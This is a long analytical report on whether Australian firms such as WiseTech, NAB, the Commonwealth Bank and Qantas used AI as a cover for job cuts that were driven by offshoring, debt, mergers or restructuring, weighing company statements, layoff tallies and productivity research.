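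All of this evidence is about software, but WiseTech also planned to cut customer service. Michael West Media's headline, *AI writing on the wall as WiseTech to cut 2000 coders* (2026), leaves out the customer service workers. Appoo told Reuters that employees who dealt directly with customers would still need a lot of personal contact, which seems hard to reconcile with a plan to cut customer service by up to half. An AI system could answer routine questions and leave the rest to people, but none of Appoo's examples show one doing so.

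WiseTech had other reasons to cut jobs. In August 2025 it bought e2open, an American supply-chain software company, for US$2.1 billion. WiseTech had more than 3,600 employees that June, according to the news report *'Over': 2000 Jobs Axed in AI Transformation*, and about 7,000 by February. Companies that merge usually have two teams doing similar work. Even after cutting 2,000 jobs, WiseTech would be considerably larger than before the purchase.

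WiseTech had borrowed heavily to buy e2open. At the end of 2025 its net debt was 3.2 times its yearly operating earnings, and it hoped to reduce this to about 2.5 times by mid-2027, roughly when the job cuts would end. The purchase also made the group less profitable. Operating earnings were 38% of revenue, compared with 51% without e2open and certain one-off costs. Cutting e2open's staff would help with both problems, whether or not AI could do their work.

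In its defence, WiseTech had already reached its merger savings target of US$50 million a year in January. The 2,000 cuts came on top of that, so removing duplicate jobs probably can't explain all of them. But WiseTech called the cuts the next phase of an efficiency programme it had announced with its previous annual results. The sentence in the announcement that gives the number 2,000 mentions "higher-margin recurring revenue" and a "higher-performance culture" but not AI, although it appears under the heading "AI transformation program".

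WiseTech's share price was also low. It rose 11.1% on the day of the announcement, when the company also reported better profits than analysts expected, but remained 68% below its November 2024 peak. Manekar and Thomas attribute the fall mainly to allegations about WiseTech's founder, Richard White, and partly to worries about AI. The low share price gave WiseTech a reason to please investors, but the debt and the merger are stronger evidence about why it cut these particular jobs, because they directly affected what it could afford and how many people it employed.

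### Did AI cause 4,450 technology layoffs?

*AI blamed for every Australian tech sacking this year* (Information Age, March 2026) reported that Australian technology firms had laid off 4,450 workers since January, all because of AI. Telstra, Atlassian and WiseTech account for nearly all of that figure, which made the Australian job losses look like a clear case of automation. In August, Information Age described the total as "nearly 4,500" in its coverage of Qantas.

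The count came from RationalFX, which The Manila Times' *Tech layoffs top 45,000 in early 2026* (2026) describes as a London-based foreign exchange and financial research firm. Its analyst, Alan Cohen, gathered announcements from the news site TechCrunch, the tracking sites TrueUp and Layoffs.fyi, and the notices that American employers must file before mass layoffs. IT Edge News' *Oracle and Amazon's AI spending spree coincides with 80,000 global tech layoffs* (2026) lists only four companies in the Australian total: WiseTech (2,000 jobs), Atlassian (1,600), Telstra (650) and the online design marketplace Envato (200).

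Many of these jobs were not in Australia. *From WiseTech to Atlassian* (Dynamic Business, 2026) reports that RationalFX counted 3,600 layoffs in Sydney. That is exactly the worldwide total for Atlassian and WiseTech, so RationalFX seems to have assigned every job to the city where the company has its headquarters. About 1,120 of Atlassian's cuts were in other countries, so at most about 3,330 of the 4,450 jobs were in Australia. The true number is almost certainly lower, because WiseTech's employees are also spread across many countries. Not all of these people had lost their jobs by March. WiseTech's cuts would continue into the 2027 financial year, and Telstra's 650 was the number it had proposed before consulting staff.

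The comparison with 2025 is also a poor guide to the trend. RationalFX found only about 874 Australian technology layoffs in all of 2025, which made the first ten weeks of 2026 look five times worse. But Telstra alone cut more than 1,000 jobs in the second half of 2025, so RationalFX must have missed at least some of those cuts, though it included Telstra in its 2026 count.

The weakest part of RationalFX's analysis is its treatment of causes. On 9 March it published a report that linked 9,238 layoffs worldwide to AI. Its list of the largest cuts, reproduced by IT Edge News (2026), includes WiseTech but not Telstra, although Telstra's 650 job cuts would have ranked sixth. The eight companies listed account for all but 40 of the layoffs, so the total cannot include Telstra's 650. Yet by 13 March RationalFX was saying that AI had been a key driver at all four Australian companies. In a later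 version, it says that Telstra "explicitly framed" its cuts as part of a shift towards AI-assisted work, but Telstra had denied that AI was replacing the enterprise roles.

RationalFX also defines AI-caused layoffs very broadly. It calls the cuts at Oracle, the American software company, "entirely AI-driven" because Oracle was moving resources into AI infrastructure, which means cutting jobs to pay for AI. Cohen wrote that automated systems were in many cases "still far from ready to replace" human labour, but the headline number didn't reflect this doubt and kept circulating. A later tally of AI-linked layoffs in the Oman Observer (2026) gives 4,520 for Australia, comprising cuts at the same four companies and 70 jobs at the software firm Culture Amp.

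Of the three large companies in the original count, only WiseTech said AI was making most of the jobs unnecessary. Even if Envato said the same and both companies were entirely right, AI would explain 2,200 of the 4,450 layoffs, just under half.

### Which company has the best evidence?

WiseTech offered the most evidence that AI could do its employees' work, but it also made by far the largest claim. Its examples make it likely that AI allowed some of the cuts to development teams, but they don't justify a figure of up to half, and they provide almost no evidence about customer service. WiseTech also had a recent merger and a large debt, which makes it the most open of the three to the charge of AI washing. Still, the published facts support no stronger conclusion than that AI was only part of the reason for the cuts.

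Atlassian claimed less and is easier to believe. It said it wanted money for AI, sales and profit, and it has since delivered the profit. Its explanation is weaker on AI spending, because a company that cuts 1,600 jobs to "self-fund" an investment should be able to say roughly how large that investment is.

Telstra did not attribute the cuts to AI, and the movement of work to Infosys and India supports its denial, except perhaps in the international division. Its critics have a better case when they ask how many of the venture's roles went to India, which Telstra had not confirmed when it announced the cuts.

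## Does the accusation fit the banks and Woolworths?

The accusation mostly doesn't fit, because these companies rarely gave AI as the reason for their job cuts. The clear exception is the Commonwealth Bank, which said in 2025 that a voice bot had made 45 call-centre jobs unnecessary and then admitted it was wrong. The supermarket chain Woolworths said openly that it was sending office jobs to Asia. The largest case, at National Australia Bank (NAB), is harder to judge because the bank has explained so little.

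### What the unions accuse the banks of

The ACTU's Melissa Donnelly mentioned "the big banks" in November 2026 when she demanded transparency and consultation, but she didn't say which bank had used AI as a cover. Jose and Chen describe unnamed companies that are growing in Asia without mentioning AI. NAB is probably one of them, because Duneja makes the same point and links to an article about NAB's expanding teams in India and Vietnam.

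The Finance Sector Union (FSU), which represents bank staff, has usually accused the banks of something other than AI washing. In September 2025, in *Shame*, it said profitable banks were replacing workers in secure jobs with "offshoring and automation". Its president, Wendy Streets, said the whole sector was "driving the same agenda", according to MPA's *Lenders sharpen knives as NAB joins ANZ in sweeping job cuts*.

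If the banks are automating these jobs, they aren't AI washing. The FSU treated automation as one of the real causes, whereas the ASU says AI is an excuse at Qantas. Each union could be right about its own employers, but Donnelly's phrase makes the two complaints easy to confuse.

### NAB's plan to cut 2,500 roles

On 20 October 2026, NAB announced that it would cut up to 2,500 roles, about 6% of its workforce, with up to 1,500 going before the end of the year. Information Age's *NAB cutting 2,500 staff amid 'rapid technological change'* (2026) says the rest would go by mid-2027, but NAB gave the period as its 2027 financial year, which ends in September. Staff learned of the plan in an email sent at the same time as the notice to shareholders. The email didn't list the departments or roles that would go, according to The New Daily's *How NAB workers found out about layoffs* (2026).

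NAB said it was particularly focused on shrinking its corporate functions, and that there would be "no material impact" on customer-facing banking roles. It had also made deeper changes to senior management. It expected to spend A$300 million on redundancy, redeployment and reorganisation, up from about A$80 million in each of the previous two years (Tchetchenian, 2026, *NAB swings the axe with bank to cut 6% of workforce*). It would also use fewer consultants and contractors.

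Andrew Irvine, NAB's chief executive, said the changes would help customers by "reducing duplication and speeding up decision making". *NAB to slash 2,500 jobs* (Ell, 2026) quotes his statement at length, and it doesn't mention AI. The closest reference is to "rapid technological change", which NAB listed last, after a harder economy, customers' rising expectations and competition, among the pressures it said it would be better placed to handle after the cuts.

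NAB said the cuts would help it cope with new technology, but it didn't say new technology had made the jobs unnecessary. Information Age reads this loosely when it calls technological change one of NAB's key reasons for cutting jobs.

The FSU met NAB's managers that day and asked about AI. The union said the managers "refused to confirm" whether it was the cause. The FSU therefore suspected that AI might be behind the cuts and that NAB wasn't admitting it, which is close to the opposite of AI washing. Helen Bird, a corporate governance specialist at Swinburne University, also suspected AI, and told Ell that it would probably replace many of the jobs. 4BC's *Mass job cuts and AI excuses* (2026), a radio discussion prompted by the NAB announcement, considered whether companies were using AI and economic pressure to hide poor workforce planning. NAB hadn't used AI as an explanation, so only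 the part of that charge about economic pressure could apply to it.

NAB's executives had discussed AI and jobs in public before the announcement. In August, Irvine told a business conference that "some roles will go" because of AI, some would change and others would appear. On 9 October, eleven days before the cuts, Pete Steel, who runs technology and AI at the bank, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI. He began to say NAB hadn't lost roles to AI, then corrected himself and said it hadn't lost full-time equivalent employees. He said NAB had moved people into customer-facing roles instead, but this would "only go so far".

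Steel's correction suggests that AI had already taken over some work at NAB, and that the bank had found other jobs for the people who used to do it. But if no employee had lost a job to AI by 9 October, AI is unlikely to be the main reason for cutting 1,500 roles by Christmas. NAB could have been planning its first AI layoffs when Steel spoke, though nobody has produced evidence of that.

Irvine later said that AI did not drive the changes and attributed them to duplication, competition and a softening economy, according to EconoTimes' *NAB, Qantas, Canva and Atlassian Announce Workforce Changes* (2026). EconoTimes doesn't quote him or report where he spoke. According to a summary on NAB's *Executive Leadership Team updates* page, he discussed the workforce changes with a parliamentary economics committee two days before the article appeared, so he may have made the comments there.

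At NAB's first investor day on AI, on 30 November, Steel and the chief financial officer sidestepped questions about staffing, according to press reports cited in *NAB's AI strategy is "just behind". The hard part is the people* (Neely, 2026). If NAB had wanted credit for saving labour with AI, the event would have been a good place to claim it.

NAB may have been cutting jobs partly to pay for technology. NAB said the smaller workforce would help it "prioritise growth and technology initiatives", and Reuters' *Australia's NAB to cut up to 2,500 jobs* (2026) also describes funding growth and technology as part of the purpose. Atlassian gave a similar explanation, but it named AI, which NAB didn't. NAB also doesn't seem to be cutting jobs to fund a race in AI. Steel told investors that "just behind" the leading banks was probably the right place for NAB, because it might otherwise spend too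 much on tools that would soon be common.

More than 400 NAB workers had asked for voluntary redundancy, the FSU said in Information Age's *NAB apologises after email error reveals layoffs early* (2026). A bank replacing particular jobs with software would need the people in those jobs to leave, and they may not be the ones who volunteer. Seeking volunteers therefore fits a general reduction better than automation, though this is weak evidence because NAB can turn volunteers down. The FSU's accusation in November that NAB was "blaming technology" was about automated emails that had told these volunteers the outcome before their managers could, not about the reason for the cuts.

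### NAB's growth in India and Vietnam

NAB has been much more open about hiring in Asia. In May 2026, according to Newell, the bank said it would hire another 1,000 people at its offices in Vietnam and India. These are NAB's own employees, so the bank is offshoring the work without outsourcing it.

The May plan followed two smaller rounds in which NAB cut jobs in Australia while adding them in Asia.

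| Date | Roles to be cut | New roles in Australia | Roles added in or moved to India and Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 410 | No figure | 127 |
| March 2026 | 447 | 277 | 237 |
| May 2026 | No figure | No figure | About 1,000 |
| October 2026 | Up to 2,500 | No figure | About 180 |

NAB's March figures are the most revealing because they include both the jobs cut in Australia and the jobs added in Asia. Net FM's *NAB announces 170 more job cuts, creating more roles overseas* reports that the bank's headcount would fall by 170 in Australia and rise by 237 in Asia, a net increase of 67. If software had taken over the work, NAB's total headcount should have fallen. However, the new employees weren't necessarily doing the old jobs. The Nightly's *NAB cuts jobs in Australia as it increases overseas workforce* reports that the bank's "innovation centres" in India and Vietnam employ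 analysts, data engineers, software engineers and operations specialists.

By contrast, NAB told the FSU that under the October plan it would move about 180 roles to its offices in Vietnam and India, about 7% of the 2,500. If those figures are right, offshoring explains only a small part of the largest cut.

That percentage could be too low if some of the 1,000 people NAB planned to hire in Asia take over work from the corporate departments it is shrinking. All 1,000 would equal 40% of the 2,500 roles. But Newell describes the May hiring as part of a shift of IT and technology jobs, while the October cuts targeted corporate functions and management, so the overlap is probably small. NAB could settle this by publishing a breakdown of the 2,500 roles by department and country.

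Most of NAB's staff are still in Australia. In March it had more than 38,000 employees, about 29,000 of them in Australia, according to AllMind AI's *National Australia Bank to cut 170 jobs amid offshore expansion*, an automated news summary. The other 9,000 or so can't all be in Asia, because NAB also owns Bank of New Zealand. If all 2,500 cuts were in Australia, they would be nearly 9% of the bank's staff there, rather than 6%. NAB said in March that its Australian workforce had grown over the previous five years.

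In 2025, a NAB spokesperson said that "having a global workforce" let the bank work across time zones and serve customers faster, according to iTnews' *NAB makes cuts to technology and enterprise operations division*. NAB doesn't present its Asian offices as a way of saving on wages, but Angela Knox, a management professor at the University of Sydney, said in AAP's *Bank cuts continue with NAB to shed hundreds of jobs* that it was "no coincidence" that labour costs were lower in Vietnam and India. She also thought the rollout of AI was among the pressures behind the banks' cuts.

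A team in Hanoi can finish a report while Melbourne sleeps, but NAB probably considered the difference in pay too. Leaving out wages probably makes its explanation incomplete, but it isn't AI washing, because NAB didn't use AI to explain where the jobs went.

### The Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

Unlike NAB, the Commonwealth Bank, the country's largest, attributed job cuts to AI. In July 2025 it told the FSU that it no longer needed 45 people in its call centres because a new voice bot was answering customers' simpler questions. The bank said the bot had reduced calls to staff by about 2,000 a week.

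The union said this was untrue. Its members reported that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones because the remaining staff couldn't keep up. The FSU took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal.

In August the Commonwealth Bank backed down and admitted that it had been wrong to assess the 45 roles as redundant and hadn't properly considered everything relevant to how many staff it needed. The bank apologised, as Retail Banker International's *NAB to cut over 400 jobs* also notes, and let the employees choose between keeping their jobs, moving to other jobs and leaving.

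The union's evidence was good because it concerned what happened to the work. A call centre with more staff than it needs doesn't usually ask supervisors to answer calls. The bank's figure of 2,000 calls a week, even if accurate, was also a poor argument for the cuts. Forty-five people working a standard 38-hour week provide 1,710 hours of labour, or about 51 minutes for each of those calls. If staff spent only two-thirds of their time on the phone, it would still be 34 minutes. A call that a bot can handle, such as one about a card's delivery date, is much shorter. At ten minutes a call, the bot would have saved about 333 hours a week, the work of about nine people, or perhaps 13 after allowing for breaks and training.

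The bank may have included other savings in its calculation. Or it may have cut the jobs because it expected the bot to improve by next year, which would make this a case of anticipated replacement. But it told the union that calls had already fallen, a claim its own staff could check.

This is the strongest case against any of the banks, and many critics would call it AI washing. But under the definition used for Qantas and the others, job cuts are AI washing only if their main cause was something other than AI, and there is little evidence of that here. The bot was real, and there was no sign that the bank was moving these particular jobs to India. The bank also withdrew the cuts when it accepted that the bot hadn't removed enough work. If its real aim had been to save the wages of 45 people, it could have looked for another reason to let them go.

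The withdrawal isn't conclusive, because the bank was facing a tribunal and bad publicity, and a new explanation would have been embarrassing. Managers who wanted the savings might also have accepted the 2,000 figure without much scrutiny. Still, the most likely explanation is that the bank believed its claim about the bot and failed to check it before moving to cut 45 jobs that the bot couldn't do.

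It is less clear whether the accusation fits later cuts at the Commonwealth Bank. In February 2026 the bank proposed to cut 300 jobs, mostly in technology, according to The Nightly. It already had a sizeable operation in India, as MPA reported in 2025, so it could have moved some of the work there. But growth in India would prove offshoring only if the new employees took over work from the people who left. The voice bot case doesn't explain the 300 cuts either, because they involved different jobs and the bank could have been wrong about AI in 2025 and right in 2026.

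### ANZ and Westpac

ANZ (2025) announced in September 2025 that about 3,500 employees would leave by September 2026, citing duplication and internal complexity. Nuno Matos, who had become chief executive in May, added that the bank was stopping work that didn't support its priorities, according to finews.asia's *ANZ to Cut 3,500 Jobs in Major Overhaul*. About 1,000 contractors would also be affected. Information Age later counted them as part of the 3,500, but ANZ's own statement refers to 3,500 employees, so the contractors were probably additional. The FSU said the cuts would affect 14% of workers in the technology and retail divisions. A new chief executive stopping low-priority work is an ordinary explanation for a restructure and doesn't depend on AI, though it may not be the whole explanation.

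The FSU said in March that Westpac had cut more than 200 jobs over several weeks in early 2026, and the union expected more cuts. Westpac also has a sizeable operation in India, so offshoring is possible. But we don't know the bank's reasons for the cuts or where the work was done afterwards, so there isn't enough evidence here to support any accusation.

### Woolworths

In June 2026, Woolworths openly declared that it was offshoring work, announcing that it would send hundreds of finance, human resources and IT jobs to Asia. Newell reports that the company said it needed to "remain competitive with the rapid expansion of international players in the market", a commercial reason that implies lower costs.

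These are mostly the same kinds of jobs that Qantas decided to send to India five months later. Like the Coles deal, the move helps Qantas's critics because Woolworths could explain it without citing AI.

Critics can still fault Woolworths for the decision, or for describing it vaguely. "Hundreds" could mean 200 or 900, and "remain competitive" is a euphemism for using cheaper labour. But most readers would understand what was happening. The department store chain David Jones also gave conventional reasons when it announced job cuts in November. It cited difficult trading, online competition and weak household spending, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Job cuts mount across corporate Australia in 2026* (2026).

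### Which cases are AI washing?

None of these cases clearly meets the definition. The Commonwealth Bank comes closest because it incorrectly gave AI as the reason for its job cuts.

| Case | Main reason the company gave | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank, 45 call-centre jobs | A voice bot had reduced calls | A false claim of replacement, probably a mistake |
| Commonwealth Bank, 300 jobs | No reason reported | Too vague to classify |
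| NAB, expansion in India and Vietnam | Benefits of a global workforce | Openly declared offshoring |
| NAB, up to 2,500 roles | Duplication and slow decisions | Too vague to classify; a small part is offshoring |
| ANZ, about 3,500 employees | Duplication and complexity | A general restructure, with no AI claim |
| Westpac, more than 200 jobs | No reason reported | Too vague to classify |
| Woolworths, hundreds of jobs | International competition | Openly declared offshoring |

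A vague explanation for job cuts doesn't clear a company of the accusation. "Duplication" can mean that two teams do the same work, or that a new team in Asia has already learned to do an Australian team's work. NAB's silence about AI doesn't prove that AI played no part, especially as Steel expected AI to change the size of the workforce eventually.

But the vagueness also makes it hard to accuse NAB of using AI as a cover, because the FSU couldn't get the bank to say whether AI was involved.

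## Can AI be the cause when the work goes to people overseas?

AI can be one of the causes, but if a company moves the work before automating it, lower wages will probably account for most of the savings. Qantas, for example, plans to transfer work to Accenture's staff first and automate it later. Uri Gal asked Jose and Chen why other people would have to take over the jobs first if AI was making them redundant.

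If people overseas are now doing the work, that is strong evidence against any claim that AI has already replaced the Sydney workers, but AI could still be a reason for the move. A company could argue that a contractor has to reorganise the work before automating it, that AI tools have made overseas staff better at the work, or that AI will soon shrink the overseas teams as well.

### Moving work in order to automate it

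Reorganising work before automating it makes sense. Suppose a company's offices in Sydney, Melbourne and Perth each approve staff expenses by different rules, some of them unwritten. A contractor takes over all the claims, writes down how each office handles them and settles on one set of rules. For some months its employees apply those rules by hand and note the claims that don't fit. Its programmers then have one procedure to automate instead of three, and a record of difficult cases for testing the software. The contractor can also reuse much of the software for other clients, so it can afford to spend more on it than any one client could.

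Some outsourced work has gone first to people and then to AI. Genpact, an outsourcing company that grew out of General Electric's back office in India, sells AI agents for accounts payable, the work of checking and paying suppliers' invoices. It told investors that it had signed contracts worth more than US$200 million for these agents, and that some existing clients had switched to them from contracts based on the number of staff. Accounts payable is similar to the finance work in the Qantas deal.

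However, new clients accounted for more than 40% of the value of those contracts. Genpact's staff can't have spent years processing these clients' invoices by hand, so a long period of manual work doesn't seem essential. The need for one team with one set of rules also explains why work might leave three separate offices, but not why it should leave the country. And moving the work can make it harder to automate, because the employees who know the unwritten rules are losing their jobs and have little reason to explain those rules carefully to the contractor.

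The terms of the contract determine who benefits from the automation. A contractor might supply 100 people for A$4 million a year and find that software can do the work of 30 of them. If the client pays per head, its bill falls by A$1.2 million. The contractor loses that revenue, so it has a reason to automate slowly. If the price is fixed, the contractor keeps the A$1.2 million, less what it spends on the software. It also keeps the saving if it charges for each invoice it processes, at least until the client negotiates a lower rate. The two companies can compromise on a price that falls by a set amount each year, or on a formula for splitting the savings.

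In practice, clients and contractors both seem to benefit from the AI productivity gains. According to IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026), the bank BNP Paribas reviewed the results of 15 Indian IT companies and found that clients were demanding "pass-back of the productivity gains", which was shrinking older contracts. But Genpact said that its revenue and gross margin from clients that switched to AI agents had grown by more than it had reported at an earlier investor day. Two of India's largest contractors, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and Infosys, kept their operating margins at 24% and 21% in the September quarter. *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) attributes this partly to AI, which suggests that clients hadn't captured all of the gains.

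The Qantas deal runs for seven years, according to International Business Times' *Qantas to Cut 850 Corporate Jobs and Move Roles Offshore* (2026), so the pricing terms could matter a great deal. If the price is fixed, Qantas would save nothing more during those years, however much of the work Accenture automated. But Accenture might have offered a lower price because it expected to automate. AI would then be saving Qantas money from the first day, even while people still did all the work, and the saving would look to an outsider like one from cheap labour.

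### AI tools that make distant staff better at the work

Good evidence shows that AI can improve offshore work, at least in customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 support agents working for a large software company, which gave them an AI assistant at different times. The assistant monitored each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30%, while the best agents gained little. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

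The assistant also improved the agents' English, especially outside the United States, and customers became less likely to ask for a manager. Slow training, poor English and unhappy customers are common reasons not to send support work overseas, so AI could plausibly be the deciding factor for some companies.

AI can't have sent the work overseas at this company, because most of it was already there. Over four-fifths of the agents were outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines, according to the Philippine news site Rappler. The study therefore shows that AI made offshore staff better at their work, not that it led anyone to use them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or total hiring. They thought companies might respond to the gains by hiring more novices or by developing AI to replace them.

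The results may not apply to finance or procurement either. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, notes from earlier research that AI seems to help less experienced workers most in customer support but may favour experienced workers in jobs where it adds to what they already know. Negotiating with a supplier may be more like the second kind of work, in which case AI would do less to help a new team in India catch up with an experienced one in Sydney.

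Programming provides a more direct test, because economists have measured where companies hired after they adopted AI. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) followed 5,414 multinational firms that already stored their code on GitHub, a platform owned by Microsoft, where Dillon works. GitHub launched its AI coding assistant Copilot for large companies in January 2023. Each firm reviewed its GitHub contract on a schedule set before Copilot existed, and buying Copilot was easier during a review. This let Raymond and Dillon compare firms with early reviews to similar firms with later ones, which is much fairer than comparing eager adopters with everyone else.

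They found that adopting Copilot cut quarterly hiring of technical staff by 29% after a year, but did not increase the number of people leaving. The fall was concentrated among junior employees in jobs with a lot of coding. There was no sign that firms shifted their hiring to India. Among the 4,509 firms with staff there, technical hiring a year after the review was about 6% lower in India and 3% lower in the firm's home country. (These figures are smaller than 29% because many firms that had a review did not buy Copilot.)

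The India result is too imprecise to settle the question, since the true effect could be anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of about a third. The study also counts only the firms' own hiring, so it would miss work in India that they handed to a contractor such as Accenture. And the data end in June 2025, before Anthropic and Cursor launched enterprise versions of their competing coding tools. Still, the best available study provides no support for the idea that AI moves technical work offshore.

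Raymond and Dillon suggest why the effect might go the other way. Companies tend to send well-defined tasks overseas because those are the easiest to explain to a distant team, and the same tasks may also be the easiest to automate. A company may also find it less awkward to stop hiring in another country than at its headquarters.

A simpler reason to doubt that AI often decides whether work moves overseas is that the difference in pay is already so large. Suppose a job costs A$120,000 a year in Sydney and A$40,000 in India, and that someone in India initially gets through 70% as much work. The same amount of work then costs about A$57,000 in India, so moving it saves the company A$63,000. If AI raises the Indian worker's output to 85% of the Sydney worker's, the saving grows to about A$73,000, but the company already had a strong reason to move the job without the extra A$10,000. AI makes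 the difference only where something other than cost was in the way, such as too many errors or poor English. Coles and Woolworths both moved office work to Asia without mentioning AI, so they evidently didn't need it to overcome such an obstacle.

### Hiring and layoffs at the outsourcing companies

If AI is also removing jobs at the contractors, the transfer to India might be only a brief stage before automation. Some evidence supports this. TCS, India's largest IT services company, laid off nearly 20,000 people in 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). Neeti Sharma, head of the staffing company TeamLease Digital, told the newspaper that layoffs were outpacing replacement hiring in software maintenance, manual testing and technical support, particularly among people with five to twelve years' experience. Sharma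 said AI was reducing the need for routine work in these jobs. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) also lists pressure on prices from AI among the causes of weak demand, alongside economic uncertainty and geopolitical turmoil.

But the largest contractors were growing again in 2026. India's top five IT services companies added 16,055 people between April and September, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, when the TCS layoffs held the total down. Recent graduates made up 60–65% of the increase. TCS grew for three quarters in a row and had 598,056 employees by the end of September (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*). Only Wipro shrank substantially in the September quarter.

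Accenture, which will take over the Qantas work, employs about 814,000 people, according to its *Fact Sheet*. In March 2026 it told investors that it would hire more entry-level staff that financial year than the year before. Accenture's *Second Quarter Fiscal 2026 Conference Call Transcript* describes this as "important for our financial model". A contractor that expected AI to take over most junior work within a year or two would have little reason to hire more juniors. But the plan covers the whole company, so it can't show what will happen to the teams that process invoices.

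Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsight, compared growth in the Indian contractors' staff, which was 3–4% a year, with growth in the industry's revenue, which was 2–4%. If AI were doing much more of the work, revenue should be growing faster than staff. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a contractor that passes its savings on to clients can get more work out of each employee without earning more money. Also, most of these companies' business is in software and IT support, not the payroll and procurement work that Qantas is sending to Accenture.

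So far, AI seems to have changed whom the contractors hire more than how many people they employ. If it later shrinks their teams, the Sydney workers will already have lost their jobs.

### How much of the saving comes from AI?

When a company both moves jobs overseas and automates them, you can't tell from the total saving how much AI contributed. Suppose there are 100 jobs at the same illustrative costs, A$120,000 each at home and A$40,000 each abroad, and every worker does the same amount of work. AI can remove 30 of the jobs in either country. The example leaves out redundancy pay, the cost of moving the work and the cost of the AI.

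If the company moves all 100 jobs first, it saves A$80,000 on each, or A$8.0 million a year. AI then removes 30 jobs that cost A$40,000 each, saving another A$1.2 million. Relocation accounts for 87% of the A$9.2 million total. If the company uses AI first, it removes 30 jobs that cost A$120,000 each and saves A$3.6 million. Moving the remaining 70 then saves A$5.6 million. The total is the same, but relocation accounts for 61% of it.

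The two methods give different results for the 30 jobs that AI can remove. Eliminating one of these jobs saves A$120,000. Counting relocation first credits it with A$80,000 of the saving and AI with A$40,000, while counting AI first credits AI with the full amount. The results therefore differ by A$80,000 per job, or A$2.4 million in total. If AI can remove 80 of the jobs, the difference rises to A$6.4 million.

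| Jobs AI can remove | What happens first | Saved by moving | Saved by AI | Relocation's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Move | A$8.0 million | A$1.2 million | 87% |
| 30 | AI | A$5.6 million | A$3.6 million | 61% |
| 80 | Move | A$8.0 million | A$3.2 million | 71% |
| 80 | AI | A$1.6 million | A$9.6 million | 14% |

With powerful AI, then, a company could attribute most of the A$11.2 million saving to either relocation or AI, and the arithmetic would support either description. But a company that actually moves the work first has a weak case for attributing most of the saving to AI. At these wages, relocation would account for two-thirds of its savings even if AI later removed all 100 jobs, because each job would by then cost so little.

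The example also sharpens Gal's question. If AI could remove 80 jobs immediately, the company could save A$9.6 million a year without sending any work overseas. Moving the other 20 jobs would save only another A$1.6 million, so training 100 people in India would hardly be worthwhile. A company that moves all 100 jobs first therefore probably expects AI to take some time to replace workers, or to remove far fewer than 80 jobs.

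If AI won't be ready for years, a company can rationally move work overseas first, even if it has great faith in AI. Suppose the software arrives three years into a seven-year contract and then removes 80 jobs. Keeping the work in Australia until then would save A$38.4 million over the seven years. Moving it overseas at once and automating later would save A$68.8 million, but A$56 million of that, or 81%, would come from lower wages.

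All these figures hold only if the client receives the savings from AI. If the contractor charges a fixed price and keeps those savings, everything the client saves comes from relocation.

### What a company would have to publish

To do this calculation for a real company, outsiders would need to know how many jobs it is cutting in Australia and what those jobs cost, including overheads. They would also need to know the contractor's price for each year, how many people the contractor will assign to the work, any rule for sharing later savings, and one-off costs such as redundancy pay and new software.

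The company would then have to estimate how many jobs AI could remove, and by when. It should do this both for the plan it chose and for keeping the work in Australia, because the second estimate shows what AI could have saved without cheaper labour. A careful board would have asked for that comparison before approving the deal, so the company may already have it.

Companies that want to keep their contract prices confidential could publish ranges instead, or say what share of the expected saving comes from lower labour costs.

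After the work moves overseas, the most useful figure would be the number of people doing it each year. If 850 jobs in Sydney became 800 in India and 780 remained three years later, AI would have removed very few. If the number fell to 300 while the amount of work stayed the same, the company's claims about AI would look much more credible, provided the contractor hadn't just moved the other 500 jobs to another team.

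## Why would a company name AI as the reason?

Naming AI can make job cuts look like progress instead of a sign of trouble. But it can also alarm staff and customers, and there is little evidence that investors reward it, so some companies have good reason to play down AI's role.

### The case for naming AI

Uri Gal told Jose and Chen that an Australian company risks criticism if it admits it is cutting jobs to save money, but can look "innovative and forward-looking" if it says the cuts are part of a move to AI. Oxford Economics suspected a similar motive in the United States. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) noticed that companies often say only that they expect AI to cover the work, and thinks they mention AI because "that's what they think investors want to hear".

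The research firm Gartner gives corporate communications chiefs the same warning in *A CCO's Guide to Layoff Messaging in the Age of AI* (2026), which says less than 1% of 2025 layoffs were directly tied to AI productivity gains. That year, American employers attributed just under 5% of their announced cuts to AI. Exaggeration may explain part of the gap, but Gartner's narrow measure would also leave out jobs that a company cut to pay for AI, or because it expected AI to do the work later.

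In a poll of 1,000 US hiring managers by the careers site Resume.org, 59% said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial constraints, according to the business association NJBIA. This is the closest thing to an admission, but Resume.org benefits from publicity about hiring. Managers who emphasise AI may also be exaggerating a real cause rather than inventing one.

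### Do investors reward it?

If naming AI impresses investors, share prices should show it. Mostly they don't.

Investors used to welcome layoffs that a company presented as strategic restructuring and punish those that followed falling sales. But *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025) reports that the bank's analysts found shares had recently fallen by an average of 2% at companies that gave harmless-sounding reasons for layoffs, such as automation. These companies accounted for most of the recent increase in layoffs. Their debts and interest costs had grown faster than those of similar companies, and their profits more slowly. The analysts concluded that investors probably didn't believe the official reasons. Clifford doesn't say how many companies the analysts studied, and the result covers other kinds of restructuring as well as AI.

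Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues analysed hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years (Ma, 2026, *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*). The average share price reaction to the AI layoffs was close to zero, though shares in the payments company Block jumped.

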